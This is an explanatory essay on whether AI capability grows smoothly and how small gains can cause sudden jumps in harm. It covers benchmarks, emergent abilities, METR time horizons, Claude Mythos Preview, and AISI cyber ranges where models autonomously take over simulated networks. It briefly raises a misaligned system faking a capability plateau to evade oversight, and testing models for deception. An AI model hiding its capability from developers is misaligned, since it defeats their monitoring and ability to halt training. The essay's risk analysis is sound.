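# Continuous Capability Gains and Sudden Consequences: Thresholds in AI Risk

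## What do "continuous capability" and "sudden consequences" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly improve gradually. Each new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, tends to do somewhat better on tests than its predecessors. But the companies that build these models, and some governments, have written rules that require developers to add safeguards or submit to more scrutiny above a stated level of ability or amount of computing. Similarly, public debate often treats one model as tolerable and its successor as a turning point.

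Capability here means what a system can do when a competent user prompts and equips it well, which may be more than its developer allows or than the system is inclined to do. Capability is continuous if it changes without jumps, even if it changes quickly. A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, and researchers usually express its size as the equivalent months or years of ordinary progress. "Sudden consequences" are abrupt changes in harm, or in economic and social impact, once people use the systems. They are distinct from jumps in capability, and capability trends may be a poor guide to when they will occur.

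### How researchers measure capability

The usual instrument is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark percentages lose their value at both ends, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by fitting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to a single equation:

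score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is larger when the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of C as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

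The S-shape alone can make steady progress look like a breakthrough. Ho and colleagues found that C at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. On a hypothetical benchmark with α = 8, a line of models improving at that rate could score 0.1%, 10%, 90% and 99.9% in successive years. Something close to this happened on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% there, and its Fable 5 reached 88% within months, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The ECI rose less sharply. Epoch AI fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Fable 5 scored 161, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, so its lead over GPT-5 was a little over half of GPT-5's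 lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures capability by how long tasks take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this is estimated. METR pays skilled people to do most of its hundred-odd software tasks and times them, runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where that curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can complete, not how long it works alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

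The same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on the other. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a model line that gains ten ECI points a year roughly quadruples its time horizon each year.

Perplexity is the measure closest to the training process. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, or fragment of text, across an enormous amount of text. Perplexity shows how well the model predicts text held back from training, and lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token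 rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

### Three curves that people confuse

One curve relates inputs to measured scores. The inputs are computing power, data and research effort, and they need not move together. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that better data, optimization and model design can all raise capability without extra computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that perplexity hardly moved between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, according to METR figures cited by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The gain came almost entirely from later stages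 of training and from models that reason in writing before they answer, so anyone tracking only the first stage would have seen a plateau.

Another curve relates scores to real ability. A score does not cause ability, of course; the curve describes how much ability an observer should infer from it. In 2026 several groups found that the answer was less than the headline numbers suggest:

- Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, and the six included the two models at the top of the ECI.
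- OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In a breakdown by kind of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.
- Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Time horizons projected from capability scores are 33 and 41 times longer.

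Part of Naam's gap comes from how METR runs its tests. METR says the human completion times it uses are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does that work daily. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR added work that calls for judgment to its tests in November 2026, its staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

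Ability can also mean what a person achieves with a model's help. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains compared with working without the system, though researchers sometimes compare two systems instead. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The result may not generalize because the pilot used a single task, but the speed-up is much smaller than the leap on FrontierMath.

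The remaining curve relates capability to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats capability as a key factor in risk but an imperfect proxy for it. A model that helps chemists find medicines might also help a terrorist find toxins. The damage depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Any of these can change while the model and its benchmark scores stay the same. For example, a developer can alter the danger overnight by removing a restriction on access.

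For small changes, the slopes of the curves multiply. Suppose a 1% rise in some input raises a score by 1%, and this reflects a 1% rise in real ability. If harm at that point rises by 10% for each 1% rise in ability, the input has raised harm by 10%, and no one could have predicted that from the first two curves alone. Scores can also climb steeply with little effect on harm, if they reflect little new ability or ability that few people can use to cause harm.

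### A step and a steep slope

Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) begins with drawings of two cliffs. One is a true step, the Heaviside function, which is 0 up to a point and 1 beyond it. The other looks the same from a distance but is a very steep slope that passes through every value in between. Kulveit, who writes on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue intended goals), thinks many of the field's disagreements rest on intuitions about which kind of cliff lies ahead.

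When a capability rises steeply but continuously, some systems have it only in part. Kulveit gives the example of a large model that its developers test repeatedly for deception during training. If the ability to deceive is continuous, the model should at some stage be deceptive but bad at it. Its developers can then catch the deception, study it, try remedies, and slow down or stop. If the ability instead appears in a single jump, they get no such model, and what they learned before the jump may not apply after it. Kulveit adds that continuity does not imply safety.

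Warning time is the width of the curve's steep section divided by the speed at which development crosses it. In the hypothetical benchmark above, the climb from 10% to 90% took a year. If progress were twice as fast, the climb would take six months. If the slope were ten times steeper and the pace unchanged, it would take about five weeks, though the curve is continuous in all three cases.

One commenter under Kulveit's post illustrated this point with a system that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to far beyond any human's in 24 hours. That growth is continuous, but the commenter saw no practical difference between it and a sudden jump. Kulveit replied that a world able to build such a system would probably have seen fast-learning systems before, and that developers who control the training run can halt it if their oversight is quick enough. Another reader objected that a misaligned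 system might fake a plateau near human level until it was well past it. Kulveit's reply shows that developers can stop training even when capability rises steeply. Whether they would stop depends on effective monitoring and their willingness to act on it, which continuous growth does not guarantee.

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose 2018 writing Kulveit draws on, defined continuous but fast progress in economic terms. On his definition, AI is another, faster step in the world's existing hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The rate of change rises further without a jump. How sudden growth looks depends on the timescale of the chart. The industrial revolution took decades, but it looks like an explosion on a chart covering ten thousand years.

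Gaps in the data can also create an apparent step, because developers don't release all their models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step at Anthropic's Mythos. The data no longer fit that account once the company's unreleased models are added to the chart.

### Sudden for whom?

Another commenter on Kulveit's post put the practical boundary between continuous and sudden change at the length of an "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A change that finishes within one cycle is effectively sudden. The cycle's length varies greatly between institutions. A developer can pause a training run the same day, but a legislature could easily spend four months arranging hearings, so a change that looks smooth on a chart over those months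 could still be sudden for the legislature.

A law that takes two years to go from first draft to enforcement can be out of date when it takes effect, even if AI capability grows without a sudden jump. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, models will by then handle tasks about 11 times longer than they could when drafting began. If it doubles every four months, the pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier chart, the tasks will be 64 times longer.

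### Four kinds of line

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. For example, US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once per billion flight hours. A compute threshold is a stated number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which the European Union's AI Act sets at 10^25. A model tier is a named class of models, such as a developer's largest product line or a safety level.

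Compute is easy to count, and developers can forecast it before training begins, but it is the least directly related to harm. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. Capability falls between the two in how easily it can be measured and how closely it relates to harm. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safeguards, with risk thresholds helping to set the capability thresholds.

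Tiers fit this ordering badly because a tier's name can refer to ability or to access. Anthropic launched Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model, a phrase about ability that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Yet the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to paying subscribers, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. The two belong in the same tier if tiers measure capability, but may well belong in different tiers if they measure the harm a stranger could do with each model.

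This leaves three questions. Can harm increase suddenly while capability rises steadily, and if so, how? Why do companies and governments set thresholds at all if capability is continuous? Can a single model tier serve as the threshold?

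## Is measured capability growing smoothly?

In 2022, a group mostly from Google collected dozens of cases in which language models seemed to acquire an ability all at once. Researchers have argued since then over whether capability rises steadily. The argument began with arithmetic and exam questions, and it resumed in 2026 over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was months ahead of the trend on some measures and roughly on trend on others.

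### The emergent abilities debate

Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, falls smoothly as developers train larger models with more computing power, and developers can often forecast a large model's loss from the results of small ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes tasks that do not follow this pattern. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

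In most of the charts in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", the score stays near chance while training compute grows by several orders of magnitude, then rises sharply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models from three families did no better than guessing at around 10^22 FLOP but clearly better at 3 to 5×10^23. Some training methods showed the same pattern. For example, fine-tuning on written instructions made models worse at 7×10^21 FLOP or below and helped only at about 10^23.

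Such a curve has misled specialists. The largest GPT-3 model could not beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed a different design. Google later trained PaLM, which had broadly the same design as GPT-3, with roughly eight times the compute, and it beat chance.

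In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers grade the answers. Suppose a task has n parts, and a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets the first two right is p × p. The chance that it gets all of them right is p multiplied by itself n times. If the grader gives credit only for a completely correct answer, the expected score is therefore

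score = p^n

On a ten-part task graded all-or-nothing, a model that gets each part right 80% of the time scores 11%. At 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. A grader who counted correct parts instead would report 80%, 90% and 99% for the same answers. One more percentage point of accuracy on each part adds about 0.02 points to the all-or-nothing score when accuracy is near 50%, and about 9 points when it is near 99%.

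Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that loss falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), and for n tokens it is e^(−n × loss). This probability changes smoothly with model size, but on a chart with a logarithmic scale for model size, it looks very much like the curves that Wei and colleagues had collected. The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, since one wrong digit often goes with another.

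They then tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exactly correct answers counted, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits appeared suddenly as the models got larger. When they instead counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. They also added test questions, because 100 questions are too few to measure a success rate of one in a thousand. On the larger test, even the smallest models scored above chance.

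Schaeffer and colleagues found further evidence for this in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence, and two of them accounted for over 92% of the cases that other researchers had labeled by hand. Those two were exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model ranks the right option highest and none otherwise. On the multiple-choice grade, a model can raise its probability for the right answer from 10% to 30% and still score zero if it gives another option 35%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, its sudden gains disappeared. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

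Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose accuracy stayed flat. But they doubted that partial credit could explain all the jumps, because they also saw them on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump can come from the grading, but strict grading can still be appropriate. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical software engineers who use coding agents and judge the same underlying ability in different ways. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right at each check. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, this engineer will eventually see little difference between a good model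 and a better one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and will keep seeing large gains.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Later work found abrupt changes that remain under continuous metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same body of text and plotted their scores against loss instead of size. On eight of twelve datasets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and two language versions of a set of math word problems), models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2. The turning point remained when Du and colleagues rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous metrics, including the probability that the model gave to the right answer.

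Their curves bend at a loss of 2.2 rather than jumping. Once loss falls below that point, scores climb gradually, so developers would see weak versions of the ability before strong ones. But they would get no warning during the flat stretch before the bend. The 2.2 figure can't be carried over to another company's models, because loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

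*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also rejects the claim that changing the metric makes the jumps disappear, citing modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and some translation tasks as counterexamples. It notes that the BIG-Bench result depends on how large a rise must be, relative to the typical step between models, to count as emergent.

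Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave a different account in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Developers usually train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, with those of the same size differing only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common result, which a developer with a single model is likely to see, jumped from failure to success.

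The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. They found the same pattern in a real language model, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They reset its final layers with 80 different seeds and trained each copy further on news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies could not answer in multiple-choice format, while others scored at or above chance. A model three times larger learned the format every time. They did find one true threshold in the addition task, which no model with fewer than three layers could do. But some models succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did.

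Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when a capability appears suddenly. They used Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from many points in training and ten training runs at each size, each with a different random seed. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. The probability a model assigned to the correct number stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of this jump varied between seeds. Larger models made it earlier on average, and all ten runs did so at each of the two largest sizes, while some of the smaller models never did.

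The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw on. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterward, some focused on the preceding token and others on the place where the sequence had appeared before. When Baherwani and colleagues copied these later attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the jump is real, because the intervention changed the model but not the grading.

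These experiments used very small models. The largest Pythia model in the study has 410 million parameters, less than a four-hundredth of the size of GPT-3. Nobody trains a frontier model ten times to measure the effect of chance, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to current systems. If it does extend to them, two developers that spend the same amount on training could end up with models that have different abilities, and neither could tell from its own model how likely that outcome was.

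### The time horizon trend

Broad measures of capability average over many skills, so they can rise smoothly even if each skill arrives abruptly. METR's data show some sign of this. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it is estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The smooth curve comes largely from averaging over tasks the agent always completes and tasks it always fails.

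The formula for all-or-nothing scores also helps to explain why time horizons grow so fast. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it around to find the number of steps, H, that a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake. Setting p^H = 0.5 and solving gives

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.5% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of 138 steps, and at 99.9%, on one of 693. Each time the error rate halves, the length of task the model can complete roughly doubles. A developer who saw single-step accuracy rise by half a percentage point, then by a quarter of a point, could therefore conclude that progress was running out, even though each gain had roughly doubled that length.

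Real models depart from this formula. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. This was partly because the model became more likely to err after seeing its own earlier errors, which the researchers confirmed by planting false answers in the record. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. GPT-5 executed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, these results correspond to about one error in 3,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 600 for Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference that a short test would hardly detect.

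Extra training compute alone is unlikely to have produced the trend. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, a developer needs about 90 times as much training compute to halve the error rate. No company increases its compute by nearly that much every few months.

The doubling time is fairly well established. The original estimate, for the period since 2019, was seven months. By February 2026, METR's figure for the period since 2023 was 122.6 days, or about four months (interval 99.6 to 149.1 days), according to Akimov in *AGI Progress Journal*. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, gives a similar figure of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives 4.8 months (interval 3.8 to 5.8) for a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

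A model's time horizon is much less certain than the rate at which time horizons are growing. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML and 12 hours on METR's tasks. As Lee points out, METR's error bars for that model run from 5 to 66 hours, because it solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and left few that could establish an upper limit. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress, which is too wide to show whether a single model is half a year ahead of the trend.

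When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the upper bound on Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, or less than six weeks of progress. This matters little for the trend but more for comparisons between neighboring models. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

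The data also don't determine the shape of the curve. In its 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The independent reanalysis fitted four plausible curves to the newer data. All four matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited access to selected organizations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden advances in the history of technology, measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. It extends the previous trend to the date of the new result, then divides the gap between the two by the trend's annual rate. The same gap therefore equals more years if progress had been slow,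 and the answer depends on which trend one extends.

Anthropic publishes figures from its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes internal as well as public tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The scores of Anthropic's leading models rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6, released in February. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. At 13.6 points a year, a gain of 5.8 points would take 0.43 years, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend.

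A larger estimate also circulated, that two months had brought more than eight months of progress. Anthropic had fitted two straight lines to its scores, with the slope changing at a chosen model. With the change at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, so two months at the new pace equalled 8.6 months at the old one. But the second line covers only the two months up to Mythos Preview, so a small error in either model's score would change its slope considerably. The scores themselves imply a gain of about eight points, or six or seven months of progress at the earlier pace. With the change at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the factor was only 1.86.

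Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also reads Anthropic's index as showing about six months of progress in two. But he notes that outside analysts who converted the score to Epoch AI's scale found Mythos Preview on trend. Todd suspects that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and agentic work, and Epoch AI's to mathematics. A reader of his post pointed out that the converted score came from Anthropic's own data, and that the conversion mainly allowed a comparison with OpenAI and Google models. Both readings can be true because Anthropic had been behind the leaders on Epoch AI's index, and a company that is behind can rise far above its own trend by catching up with everyone else's.

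The evidence of a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of the index. Most of them measure how well a model develops exploits (code that takes advantage of a known flaw). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Even the low end of the Mythos interval is above the trend, though the two models' intervals overlap.

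Many people had nevertheless concluded that the two models were about equal, partly because of saturated benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on two of the standard tests, which left little room for its lead to show. The gap became clear on newer tests such as ExploitGym, which contains 898 real flaws. Even there, the raw percentage can mislead, because only an estimated 60 to 70% of the flaws allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a full score, which means that a model that exploited 60% of the flaws would be close to the maximum.

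Part of the confusion came from testing two different versions of Mythos Preview. Some evaluators had used an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The one large step that outsiders saw was therefore at least two smaller ones inside Anthropic.

Release dates can make a jump look larger or smaller than it was. If Anthropic had announced the same Mythos Preview model three months later, the company's earlier trend would have risen 3.4 points by then, and the model would have looked about two months early instead of five. A company that releases a model as soon as it is finished will seem to jump further than one that holds an identical model back for testing. Long gaps between releases also make the next model look like a breakthrough, because they hide the smaller steps that frequent releases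 would have shown.

Model size is another possible explanation. Todd noted that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times larger. General capability scores tend to rise in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so one unusually large increase in compute adds a fixed number of points. Such an increase brings forward gains that would otherwise have come later, and a company cannot keep making increases of that size. Todd considered this explanation, along with chance and catching up, more plausible than the idea that AI had already begun to speed up Anthropic's research dramatically.

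Opus 4.7 seemed to support him. Anthropic released it nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and it scored only 1.0 point above the old line, within the normal margin of error. We would expect that if Mythos Preview's lead came from its size, since Opus is a smaller class of model. But nine days is far too short for Mythos Preview to have helped much in building Opus 4.7, unless Anthropic's staff had been using it long before the announcement. Opus 4.7 therefore shows that the whole product line did not jump in April, but it is little evidence of whether the pace of development had begun to change.

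Across 21 major organizations, reports of serious software flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Yet Epoch AI could not establish that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library that developers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

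### Did the faster pace last?

METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and published its findings on November 5, 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

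This is almost exactly the lower of the two figures from April, the factor of 1.86 with the change of slope at Opus 4.5. The factor of 4.28 did not last. As of November, Mythos Preview looks more like an early and somewhat high point on a steeper line that began in late 2025 than an isolated leap. The estimates also rose as more models were added. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and that METR estimated it at 1.9 after adding the internal models.

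METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This weakens Todd's explanation for the year as a whole, although a one-off increase in size may still explain part of Mythos Preview's lead in April. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

The estimate has several weaknesses, some of which METR raised itself. METR's broader judgment of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, a wider range than the index alone would suggest. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic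 removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

All of this concerns one company, and mostly tasks that a computer can grade. The gap that Naam found between projected and real task lengths widened at OpenAI between June and October 2026. The length of the real research tasks that its models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than projections from METR's chart implied.

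## How can a small gain in capability cause a large rise in harm?

Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm each success causes. If any of these rises faster than capability, a modest improvement in a model can greatly increase harm. When people deliberately misuse a model, this can happen in at least four ways. An attack may consist of many steps that must all succeed. An attacker may be able to keep trying until one attempt works. An attack that used to lose money may become profitable. Attackers may also become faster than the people who repair the targeted software.

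The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Government testers have seen AI models go from never completing a long simulated attack to completing it most of the time. They have also measured how little another attempt costs, but not how much it helps against a real target. Nobody has yet measured a sudden increase in attackers when attacks break even, or the point at which attacks outpace repairs. The evidence for those two mechanisms comes from theoretical models and some expert judgment.

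### Chains in which every step must succeed

The formula for all-or-nothing scores applies to attacks as well as to exams. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability, whatever happened before. The whole attack succeeds 3.4% of the time if that probability is 90%, 19% if it is 95%, 52% if it is 98%, and 73% if it is 99%. Raising reliability per step by a tenth, from 90% to 99%, therefore makes the attack 21 times as likely to succeed. If the number of attempts and the harm per success stay the same, expected harm also rises 21-fold.

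The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a test of this length. "The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. It has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain, in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did so in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and a chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* shows that it got about as far as Mythos Preview on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives GPT-5.5's figure as 3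 of 10 and reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the chain in 6 of 10 runs. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it completed in 3 of 10 runs. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

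| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Runs that completed all 32 | Chance of completion if all steps were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Best US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 80% |

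Average progress rose fairly steadily, from half the chain to two-thirds and then to almost nine-tenths. The share of attempts that completed the whole chain rose from zero to three in ten and then to about two in three. An attacker who needs full control of the network cares about the completions. Consistent with this pattern, AISI saw "continued improvement" from Mythos Preview on challenges that test one skill at a time and "significant improvement" on the long simulations.

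The last column of the table is calculated from the average number of completed steps, assuming that every step has the same reliability p and that a run ends at the first failure. The expected number of completed steps is then p + p² + … + p³², so an average of 22 implies that p is about 0.976, which gives a 46% chance of finishing. Every model in the table finished less often than this calculation predicts, which suggests that some of the later steps are harder than the rest, or that runs used up their budget before the end. The evidence is weak because each model had only ten runs, and three completions in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

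A small gain in a model's skill causes a sudden jump in its chance of finishing a task only if many steps are about equally hard, because the gain then multiplies across those steps. In a chain of 31 easy steps and one hard one, the chance of finishing is almost the same as the chance of getting past the hard step, so it rises in proportion to the model's skill at that step.

AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens. Models were still making progress at that limit, so AISI expects larger budgets to produce better results. But the range has no active defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also deliberately built in a route to takeover. The results therefore show what a model can do to a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access.

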